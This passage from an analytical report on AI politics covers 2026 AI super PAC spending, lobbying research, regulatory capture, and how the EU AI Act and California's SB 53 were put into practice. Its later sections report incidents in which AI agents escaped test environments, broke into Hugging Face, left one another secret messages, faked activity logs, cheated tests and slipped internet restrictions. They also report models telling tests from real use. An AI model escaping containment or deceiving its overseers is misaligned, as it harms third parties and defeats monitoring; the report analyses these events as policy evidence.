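A company that dislikes an AI bill can bargain over its text, as several developers did in California, and it can also spend money to change which legislators it bargains with. Donors can help elect candidates who already agree with them, or attack one politician who regulates their industry to discourage others from sponsoring similar bills. A contribution may get them a meeting with a legislator or senior aide. They can also pay lobbyists to supply the drafts, figures and technical explanations that a small legislative office can't produce.

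Election spending gets most of the press coverage because it has a visible result. Deterrence is much harder to observe, since nobody can count the bills that legislators were too worried to introduce.

### The two networks of 2026

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in the 2026 midterms. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them.

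Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. In the Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*, the group's spokesman argues that a national framework would create American jobs and help win the race against China.

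These donors would also profit from lighter rules. Andreessen Horowitz has billions of dollars in AI start-ups and a large stake in OpenAI. In June, OpenAI was preparing a share offering that could value it at nearly $1 trillion (Birnbaum, 2026, *Sam Altman rules out donations in 2026 US elections, backs funding reform*). OpenAI says it is not affiliated with Leading the Future, but *'I got crushed'* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) mentions reports that the company's global policy chief helped conceive the group.

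Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First a few months later to oppose it. HR NEWS (2026) lists the group's aims as transparency requirements for frontier developers, export controls on advanced chips, and no federal override of state laws. Carson argues that the public agrees with him, citing polling in which more than 80 per cent of adults want the government to maintain rules for AI safety.

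Public First's largest known backer is Anthropic, which gave $40 million to its nonprofit arm, Public First Action. Anthropic has a commercial interest too. By June it had filed confidentially for its own share offering, after investors valued it at $965 billion. The transparency rules it supports would require its rivals to follow practices it has largely adopted already, and export controls would hold back its Chinese competitors. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026) reports critics' charge that Anthropic wants regulation in order to hinder competition. Anthropic replies that its concern about safety is genuine.

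Anthropic (2026) barred Public First Action from using either of its two gifts to influence any candidate's election. According to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, the first gift dates from February, but the restriction became public only after a reporter asked whether the gift complied with a ban on political contributions by government contractors. The restriction still leaves Public First room to spend on elections. Lawyers usually read the tax rules as letting a nonprofit of this kind spend just under half its money on election campaigns. If Public First spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it can spend almost $40 million from other donors on elections. Anthropic's Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC on the same side, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation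 advocate super PAC*.

NDTV Profit gives each group's results shortly after the election, when two of Leading the Future's races were still uncalled.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Stricter rules for AI developers | Light national rules that override state laws |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
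| Candidates who won | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%) |

These totals add up to at least $117 million. Stan cites a tracker that counted only $79 million of AI super PAC spending on House and Senate races. Spending on state races and issue advertising probably explains part of the gap.

### Why the win rates are poor evidence

Leading the Future won a larger share of its contests mostly because it chose easier ones. In Louisiana, for example, it backed Julia Letlow for the Senate, whom Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* described as the frontrunner for both the nomination and the general election in a solidly Republican state. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from federal records that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races.

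Suppose that 40 of the group's 48 candidates each had a 98 per cent chance of winning without its help, and the other eight each had a 40 per cent chance (invented figures). On average, about 42 would have won even if the group had spent nothing, so the 41 victories would be no evidence that its money had any effect.

The national swing to the Democrats distorts the results in the other direction. Leading the Future's network and a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost even though President Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024. Republicans also lost in Texas, and Republicans backed by Public First did badly too. Stan reports that in the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost. A candidate's party therefore seems to have mattered more than which AI group supported them.

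The advertisements mostly avoided AI, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), which analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. In one, Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised Ben McAdams of Utah because he "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement. Its Republican arm promoted Chris Gober of Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Even if these advertisements won votes, those votes would not be evidence of what voters think of AI policy.

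Winners also don't always agree with their backers. The network spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who then endorsed state AI regulations that its funders oppose. McAdams, one of its main beneficiaries, says he wants federal guardrails.

Field experiments can measure a campaign's effect by comparing voters it contacted with similar voters it didn't. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 experiments in which American campaigns contacted randomly chosen voters. Their best estimate of the average effect on whom people voted for in general elections was zero. They found more evidence of persuasion in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party.

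This fits Leading the Future's own strategy. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that the network spent $27.38 million on primaries because it believed money did more there to make candidates known and to shape their approach to AI. But money may contribute little to even a large primary victory. Al Olszewski lost a Republican House primary in Montana by 30 points after a Leading the Future super PAC spent $877,000 supporting his opponent, who also had Trump's endorsement. Spending of that size could rarely account for more than a fraction of such a margin.

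### The Bores primary

The most expensive test of AI money was the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. One candidate, the state legislator Alex Bores, was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, although Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* puts spending by Public First's network at just over $13 million. Other groups concerned with AI safety brought the total on his side to more than $19 million. Micah Lasher beat Bores by 39 per cent to 35.

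Lasher was always the favourite. The retiring congressman and Governor Kathy Hochul endorsed him, and former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg put at least $10 million into supporting him, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores. When Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025, Bores's odds of winning on the betting market Kalshi were 10 per cent. On the day before the vote they were 31 per cent.

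Some observers conclude that the attack helped Bores by making him famous. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, already called it "a nice boost" that November. But his odds also rose as his supporters spent millions of dollars, much of it late in the race and partly in reaction to the attack. If the attack took six points from Bores and his supporters' spending won them back, the result would be the same as if neither had any effect, so we can't tell from one election which happened.

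The campaign did little to secure a more favourable legislator. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety and promised to support a national moratorium on data centre construction. In his victory speech, he said he would take no cues from either of the two big AI companies interested in the race.

The spending makes more sense as deterrence. Leading the Future borrowed its approach from Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 Fairshake spent $40 million to help defeat Sherrod Brown, the Ohio senator who chaired the banking committee. The following year, 18 Senate Democrats voted for a law the industry had wanted on stablecoins, a kind of digital currency. Fear of Fairshake may have influenced some of them, but so may the bill's contents or the new administration's support for it.

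A deterrent campaign is cheap if it works, because one $8 million attack can worry hundreds of legislators, while the other side must convince each of them that it would come to their defense. Public First spent about a quarter of its money defending Bores and could not have done the same for 20 sponsors at once. But legislators who watched this primary also saw a little-known candidate attract more than twice as much support as opposition and come within four points of winning.

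There are signs that deterrence was weak. Illinois's governor signed a stricter law than New York's the month after Bores lost. Brockman, one of Leading the Future's backers, dropped plans to give the group another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and the group reported no new donations in the third quarter (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). In October, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

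None of this rules out an effect on individual legislators. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours tougher rules, said early in 2026 that members of both parties were scared of another Fairshake. A researcher could test for this by comparing the sponsors of AI safety bills before and after November 2025. If the attack deterred legislators, sponsorship should have fallen most among those who faced a serious primary challenge.

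Cryptocurrency was also an easier subject for this strategy because few voters cared about it. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of corporate takeover rules, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued that business lobbies do best when the public isn't paying attention. The public paid little attention to AI in 2021 but much more by late 2026, though voters still ranked it below prices as a concern. Deterrence may therefore work better on an obscure clause about auditors than on whether to regulate AI at all.

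### What lobbying and donations buy

The most thorough study of lobbying in Washington is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry, Marie Hojnacki, David Kimball and Beth Leech. They identified 98 issues by asking a random sample of lobbyists which issue each had worked on most recently, then interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed each issue for four years.

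Policy did not change on about six in ten issues, but when it did, the change was usually large. The side with more money won only slightly more often than it lost, partly because rich and poor groups were often on the same side. The researchers concluded that defenders of the status quo have the strongest advantage, because they need to stop a proposal only once.

Money may still matter. Existing policy already reflects earlier contests, which wealthy groups may have won. The study also began with issues on which somebody was already lobbying, so it could not detect issues that never reached that stage.

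For AI, the advantage of the status quo helps each network block the other. Public First wants federal safety rules, and Leading the Future wants a federal law that overrides state laws. Congress has passed neither. Either bill would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, where the Democrats will hold 56 seats. A group with a few dozen friendly legislators can therefore do much more to stop or weaken a bill than to pass one.

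Money could also give donors better access to those legislators. Kalla and Broockman tested this in a field experiment published in 2016. A liberal advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings about a bill. Everyone who would attend had donated to political campaigns, but the group told this to only a randomly chosen third of the offices. It told the others that the visitors were local constituents.

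| Who agreed to attend | Visitors described as constituents | Visitors described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Member, chief of staff or legislative director | 5.5% | 18.8% |

Because the offices received the requests at random, the difference can't come from donors living in friendlier districts. Its exact size is uncertain because only about 19 meetings involved senior people. The experiment measured who came to a meeting, not how anyone later voted. Super PACs don't give money to candidates directly, but a legislator can easily find out who paid for the advertisements that helped her.

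The evidence that donations bring companies a financial return is weaker. Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch (2020) compared companies that had donated to narrow winners with companies that had donated to narrow losers, and found no measurable gain in market value for those that had backed winners. But the law limits a corporate committee to $5,000 per candidate in each election, so this result is weak evidence about super PACs that spend a thousand times as much.

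Lobbyists often use their access to help legislators who already agree with them. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff (2006) described lobbying as a "legislative subsidy", in which a group supplies an ally with research, drafting and a count of likely votes. This lets the ally do more on the issue without changing her mind. It fits Zelizer's finding that briefings mainly prompt sympathetic legislators to act. An AI company is well placed to offer such help because it knows how its models work and most legislative offices do not.

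Clients also pay lobbyists for their connections. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen (2012) found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost about 24 per cent of their revenue when that senator left office. The lobbyists knew as much about policy as before, so the lost income must have depended on their connection to the senator.

### The AI companies' own lobbying

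Common Dreams' *Big AI is Blitzing Washington* reports that OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, nearly double its previous figure, and that Anthropic spent $3.53 million, almost triple its previous figure. The article is an opinion piece by critics of the industry, and some of its arithmetic is wrong. It says that five technology companies have 234 lobbyists working on AI, or one for every 1.5 members of Congress, but the correct ratio is one for every 2.3.

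The two developers together spent less than $6 million on lobbying, well under half of what Public First spent on Bores. Lower spending doesn't make lobbying less influential, because a lobbyist can ask for a change to one definition in a bill, while a super PAC can only help elect somebody who might later support such a change.

Companies' lobbying requests are harder to find out than their spending. Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* reported that OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz lobbied aggressively against state AI safety rules, arguing that the rules could hamper innovation and weaken the United States against China. A company's public statements may be quite different from its lobbying. In June 2023, a month after Altman recommended licensing to the Senate, *Time* magazine published a paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials in 2022, in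 which the company argued that its general-purpose models should not automatically count as high-risk under the AI Act. The two positions can be reconciled, since Altman wanted licences only for the most capable models, but a legislator who had heard only his testimony would have misjudged what the company wanted in Brussels.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that an industry bends rules, or the agency that applies them, to serve its own interests. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is the normal result of regulation, because companies care far more than the public does about the rules that govern them. In a well-known example, the Civil Aeronautics Board did not let any new company join the major American airlines between 1938 and 1978.

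Regulatory capture can make rules too weak as well as too strict. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 paper on capture. The experts worried most about no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals. Fifteen mentioned influence over the agenda as a channel for capture, 13 mentioned advocacy and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. These opinions from a small group suggest where to look for capture, but they don't measure how common it is.

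Critics say the rules that AI safety advocates propose will protect large incumbents. Fixed compliance costs are harder for small companies to bear, as in the earlier audit example. Rules can have this effect even if no incumbent asked for them. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites when the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. Within a week, the sites were using 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. They mostly dropped smaller suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17 per cent, which benefited Google and Facebook. Most of this change had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted among advertising suppliers.

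Defenders of the AI laws reply that the revenue threshold in California, New York and Illinois puts most of the cost on incumbents and gives small rivals an advantage. They can also point out that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which suggests that strict rules don't benefit those companies.

The reply works well for those three state laws, but some companies may still be acting out of self-interest. A developer may accept a rule that raises its costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs more. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which required practices the company already largely followed. Sincere concern and commercial advantage could both have motivated the endorsement, and outsiders can't tell which mattered more. They can still judge a rule by checking who pays for it, who is exempt and how much risk it would remove.

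Licensing is much more open than transparency rules to the charge that it protects established companies, because newcomers find it harder to wait for approval. When Altman proposed licences, OpenAI was already selling some of the most capable models in the world.

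## Putting AI policies into practice and measuring whether they reduce risk

A company that loses the fight over a bill can still get much of what it wants while an agency turns the law into reports, inspections and fines. Research on this stage is mostly pessimistic. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula et al., 2026) cites a review of public records that could confirm compliance with fewer than 40 per cent of 45 federal requirements on AI. Some agencies may have complied without publishing anything. But the government had placed these duties on itself, and no companies were resisting them.

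Perry and Uuk take five conditions for success from Sabatier and a fellow political scientist, Daniel Mazmanian, who based them on programmes that had worked.

1. The policy rests on a sound theory of how to make the people or companies concerned behave as intended.
2. Its instructions to them are unambiguous.
3. The officials in charge are skilled in management and politics, and committed to the goals.
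4. Organised groups, key legislators and the courts keep supporting it.
5. Later policies, or social and economic changes, do not undercut it.

They add that a government can raise an agency's capacity (its money, training and staff) more easily than its will.

The conditions work best as a checklist. They are hard to judge fairly once the outcome is known, because the managers of a successful programme tend to look skilful. They also concern only whether a policy achieves its own goals, which may not include reducing risk.

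### The EU's duties on general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act has covered developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", so its developer has extra duties. The developer must test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission's AI Office supervises these developers.

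For the first year the office could do little more than ask for cooperation. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through hired experts, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines. The theory is that developers will test carefully if a regulator can repeat their tests and punish carelessness. That is plausible as long as the office can tell careful testing from careless testing.

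The act gives little detail on what counts as adequate testing, so a group of independent experts wrote a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. A company can show that it complies with the act by signing the code or in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

The safety chapter makes the duties much more precise, especially those about documents and deadlines. For example, a developer must give the AI Office a report on each model by the time it releases the model, and must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. But each developer still decides, within limits, how much risk it will accept.

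The condition about officials is probably the weakest of the five, more because of limited capacity than a lack of commitment. The Commission put the AI Office's staff at more than 125 in 2025, but they also handle research funding, industrial policy and the rest of the act. Far fewer can judge a developer's safety tests, and AI companies compete to hire them.

A case normally starts with a request for information, and the Commission can fine a developer that gives a false answer. The Commission does not have to publish its requests, so outsiders may hear of one only if an official or the company mentions it. It has said that companies that have not signed the code can expect more requests.

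Fining a developer could take years. Under another European law, the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, in December 2025. If AI cases take as long, the developer will have replaced the model several times before the case ends. An order to reduce a risk or withdraw a model could matter more than the fine, because the Commission can issue one while the model is still in use.

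Political support has held so far, since legislators postponed other parts of the act in 2026 but left these duties in place.

### SB 53 in its first year

California's SB 53 rests on a different theory. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes it as a way to produce evidence for future policy. Because companies have most of the expertise, the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. The theory is sound for a law with such a modest aim, but the act depends much more on trust than on verification because it requires no outside audits. Ziosi and colleagues want California to strengthen independent evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

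The most visible output of SB 53 is the safety frameworks that large developers must publish, though not all of them are due to the law. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, before SB 53 took effect. The state agency that receives the incident reports, the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), acknowledges in its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* that the major developers were already doing this voluntarily. The law added a penalty for breaking the promises in a framework.

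The first public test of that penalty came in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "high" rating for cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports an allegation by the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, that OpenAI released the model without required safeguards. The group said OpenAI's own framework required special safeguards for any model with this rating, to stop the model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research.

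OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model could not. It conceded that the wording of its framework was ambiguous and that it had only substitutes for a definitive test of such independence. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and found them unambiguous. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

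Sabatier and Mazmanian's condition about clear instructions is not met here because the published framework, which the company wrote, is unclear. The state's instruction to follow it is clear enough. SB 53 also excuses a false or misleading statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, so wording with a second plausible reading helps a company defend itself. Because the law enforces companies' promises, it gives them a reason to promise less or to promise it vaguely, though its fines may be too small for this to matter much yet.

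Outsiders know even less about the incident reports. Nobody can obtain them through a public records request (CalMatters, 2025). The governor and legislators can see them, possibly after the state has removed what companies call trade secrets. According to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised summaries from 2027. Until then, the public cannot tell how many reports companies have filed, if any. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who is entitled to see the reports as a legislator and chairs the state Assembly's committee on privacy and consumer protection, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

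Gaikwad and colleagues call a similar pattern "visibility-first governance". They studied 49 policy documents from 19 states and interviewed nine members of North Carolina's council on AI. The state's rules on its own AI systems let officials see which systems agencies use, but give people few ways to challenge a decision. One document directs agencies to notify anyone AI may affect, but creates no enforceable right. Gaikwad and colleagues warn that such rules may win public trust before they protect anyone. SB 53 carries the same danger, although it lets employees sue a developer that punishes them for raising safety concerns.

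The state's capacity is improving slightly. Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, now works at the Office of Emergency Services. Another co-author has moved to Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has moved to OpenAI. These moves suggest that the state must compete hard for people who understand its law.

### Promises without a law

Governments have also relied on voluntary commitments, which are quick to agree on and need no legislative vote. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

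In a 2025 study, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored all 16 companies using only what each had made public. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, but the average was just over half. On the security of model weights, the average was 17 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54 per cent.

These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company with excellent security would score zero if it told nobody about it. The study also can't show that the promises changed anything, because companies tend to promise what they already do or plan to do. Its most useful finding is that outsiders had no way to check some of the commitments. Wang and her co-authors recommend that companies publish evidence that others can verify, showing how they meet each commitment.

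A company can also withdraw a promise. In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for the next level of capability. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The change has some logic, since a careful developer that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But this was just as true when Anthropic made the pledge, which suggests that companies keep such promises only until doing so puts them at too great a disadvantage. SB 53 did not prevent the change, because it lets a developer rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

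In September 2026, OpenAI's president and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the latest set of promises, the White House Accord, with President Trump. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes the accord as a statement of principles under which the companies will voluntarily maintain "robust internal controls". The companies also agreed to appoint outside auditors and a board committee, but they face no penalty if they don't.

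Judged by the five conditions, the accord has little beyond political support at the top. Its instructions are vague, and no agency has the job of applying them. It could still have some effect because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can treat a false public promise as deception. The FTC has already punished companies for breaking their own privacy policies. This approach works only if the promise is specific enough to be proved false. By late 2027, anyone should be able to check whether each signatory has named an auditor and published the auditor's findings.

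### Why a quiet decade proves little

A decade without a catastrophe may be due to a good law or to luck, and a simple calculation shows that the decade alone provides little evidence about which.

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 per cent a year without a law, and a law that works would halve it. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then about 90 per cent if the law does nothing and 95 per cent if it works. Someone who first thought the law equally likely to work or do nothing should, after ten years without a catastrophe, put the chance that it works at 51 per cent. It would take nearly 600 such years to reach odds of twenty to one that it works.

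A catastrophe would not settle whether the law works either. In this example, a catastrophe is twice as likely in any year if the law does nothing, so after a single catastrophe there would still be a one in three chance that the law had been reducing the risk.

For common harms, researchers get around such problems by comparing many places with and without a policy, as in the Gujarat experiment on pollution auditors. They can't do this for frontier AI, because a handful of companies build the models and most of them operate under all the laws. If California's law makes OpenAI more careful, people in Texas benefit too.

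### Indicators that stand in for catastrophes

Evaluators therefore have to rely on events that happen more often than catastrophes and seem connected to them. The most obvious choice is near misses, which aviation regulators have recorded for decades. An agent that escapes a test without hurting anyone looks like the AI equivalent.

Counts of near misses can mislead because they depend on how hard people look. Suppose developers have 40 incidents in a year and report a quarter of them, or ten. A new law then halves the number of incidents and raises the share reported to 80 per cent, so developers report 16 out of 20. Reports would rise by 60 per cent even though the law had halved the number of incidents. Reports can also fall because companies have stopped looking.

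It is also unclear what evaluators should count. About 700 agents took part in the single break-in at Hugging Face, so an evaluator could record it as one incident or 700. Developers also run more agents every month, so the number of incidents per agent could fall while the total rises. The total matters more for catastrophic risk because one agent is enough to cause a disaster.

Near misses can also be a poor measure of the risk of accidents that have different causes. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. The panel that investigated BP's American refineries found that the company had taken a falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its processes were safe. But preventing falls and cuts does little to prevent explosions. Similarly, better isolation of test environments would reduce break-ins by agents but wouldn't stop a customer from using a model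 to design a pathogen.

How much non-compliance an audit finds depends heavily on the auditor. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to have their hiring software audited for bias. The city agency in charge reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. Auditors from the state comptroller's office reviewed the same companies and, in a report published in December 2025, found at least 17 potential cases.

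Bengio and colleagues report that AI models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes in evaluations, so audits could also miss a dangerous ability before release. If an audit finds no problem, the model may be safe, the test may have been poor, or the model may have behaved differently because it was being tested.

Delaying or withholding a release seems to be better evidence, because it costs the company money. But a company may also delay a model because it lacks computing power, the model performs worse than expected, or a warning about the model's dangers makes good publicity. An unreleased model can still do harm if the company uses it internally, as the July break-in showed.

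Changes in security practice, such as stronger isolation of test computers, are the closest of these indicators to the cause of an accident. They are also the hardest for outsiders to see, as the zeros in the study of the White House commitments suggest. A regulator could address this by hiring testers to attempt the same kinds of escape from every developer's test environment twice a year and publishing the success rate. This rate would be of little use for measuring other dangers, but it would come from the same test each time and would not depend on developers' own reports.

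### Which duties applied in July 2026

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the state laws in New York and Illinois had not yet taken effect. The European Commission could not enforce the AI Act until about three weeks later, and the act may not have covered the event anyway, because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. SB 53 was therefore the only one of these laws that could be enforced at the time.

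According to Mission Local, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. As in Illinois, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Shortly before the bill passed, lawmakers narrowed several kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm.

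California's law also has a clause on deceptive models, which comes closer to applying because METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The clause covers deception only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit deception. The July test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception, so a stricter official might have decided that the clause applied. The office's spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

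Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, praises SB 53 for this restraint because it believes the state can then base rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. A narrow definition also spares a small office from sorting through trivial reports. But the largest incident of the law's first year, in July, demonstrated the risk, and the law did not require any evidence about it, even though its purpose is to collect evidence. The law also did not cover the later disclosures by Anthropic and Meta, or the hijacking of a German website in May, which Reuters linked to OpenAI's agents in September.

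Most of what the public knows comes from OpenAI's own report and from outside investigators the company chose to admit. Those investigators could look only at the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards and response had worked. A regulator with the power to demand documents would not have had to accept these limits.

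Senator Scott Wiener says his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. He is probably right about reporting, since the bill defined incidents to include a model acting on its own in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. Calvin goes further and thinks mandatory audits could have helped prevent such incidents. That is possible, but an auditor who visited once a year might easily have missed a weakness in one test environment.

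Older, more general laws have produced more action than SB 53. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI on 24 August. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened a formal investigation soon afterwards and subpoenaed the company about a month later. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, lists consumer protection, data security and privacy among the laws he is considering. The FTC is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Singh's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* calls the FTC investigation the first official US enforcement action to deal with rogue AI agents. None of these inquiries had led to a published finding by then.

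### Repairs to SB 53

The failure has started a new round of policymaking, much as critics of the stage model would expect. In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposal that developers monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential data. That describes the July break-in almost exactly. An expert who spoke to Fortune (2026) suggested that the request might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. The proposal would fill a gap whatever OpenAI's motive.

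California's government went further in November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports recommendations that the state set baseline standards itself, expand incident reporting, and gain the power to limit AI systems that design their own successors. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that licensed verification organisations would turn the standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings. Officials could order a developer to halt a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The developer could challenge the order in court.

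These proposals would provide much of the missing verification, but they have no force until the legislature passes them. They would also require far more expertise from officials. Deciding within hours whether to shut down a model that thousands of businesses depend on is much harder than receiving a form, and nobody at the Office of Emergency Services has made such a decision before.

### Why the companies paused

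OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work after the incidents. Axios reported OpenAI's first pause, and Anthropic announced its own in a post on 31 August. The Associated Press and Press Trust of India covered OpenAI's wider pause in September, and Reuters reported that the company had shelved a model. If the law had caused these decisions, legal steps would probably have come first.

| Date in 2026 | Officials | Companies |
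|---|---|---|
| 10 August | California legislators hold a hearing on the break-in | |
| 18 August | | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in part of its training |
| 24 August | Alabama subpoenas OpenAI, after a letter from 15 states earlier in the month | |
| 31 August | | Anthropic says it paused its riskier training for several weeks |
| Early September | California opens a formal investigation | |
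| By 25 September | | OpenAI pauses other training and tool use for its most capable models |
| 28 September | | Reports say OpenAI has shelved a release planned for October |
| 30 September to 1 October | FTC official confirms an industry-wide inquiry; California subpoenas OpenAI | |

Legal pressure probably did not directly cause OpenAI's first pause, since the pause came before any known subpoena and no law on frontier AI required it. An indirect influence is harder to rule out, because Axios reported that the FTC's inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, and any company whose software attacks another company can expect lawsuits under ordinary law.

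OpenAI also had a more specific obligation under a binding agreement it signed with Bonta when he cleared its restructuring in 2025. The agreement required, among other things, an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. Nobody outside the company seems to know whether that committee demanded the pause. If it did, the company still made the decision itself, but partly because of a legal agreement.

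Public pressure is a more plausible explanation for the September decisions than for the August ones. By late September, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for a slowdown, Amodei had published his essay, and OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with the websites of two US government agencies. Most of this had not happened in August, although the break-in had already brought the company a lot of bad publicity.

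The companies' own judgement is probably the main reason they paused. A developer that can't keep its agents inside a test has practical reasons to stop, because the next attack could hit a customer and it can't trust the results of tests that its agents try to cheat. The first pause was also short and covered only part of the training, which suggests it was meant to fix a problem more than to satisfy critics. Anthropic paused its riskier training six months after deleting its promise to pause, so that promise wasn't what made it stop.

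Executives consider what courts and regulators might do when they make this kind of judgement, so it isn't independent of law. The subpoenas could help separate the causes. If they produce internal documents that discuss legal liability or a duty to the attorney general, the law deserves more credit than the dates suggest.

It is unclear whether the pauses reduced the risk. On 20 September, according to Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past the restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The company had already said it had strengthened its safeguards, so the repairs were evidently incomplete. But OpenAI stopped that run and disclosed the event within a week, whereas in May it had noticed irregular activity and carried on. The September incident could mean that agents were still escaping as easily as before, or that the company had become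 much better at catching them. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing how many escapes OpenAI missed in each period.

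## How AI laws spread, are overridden and are repealed

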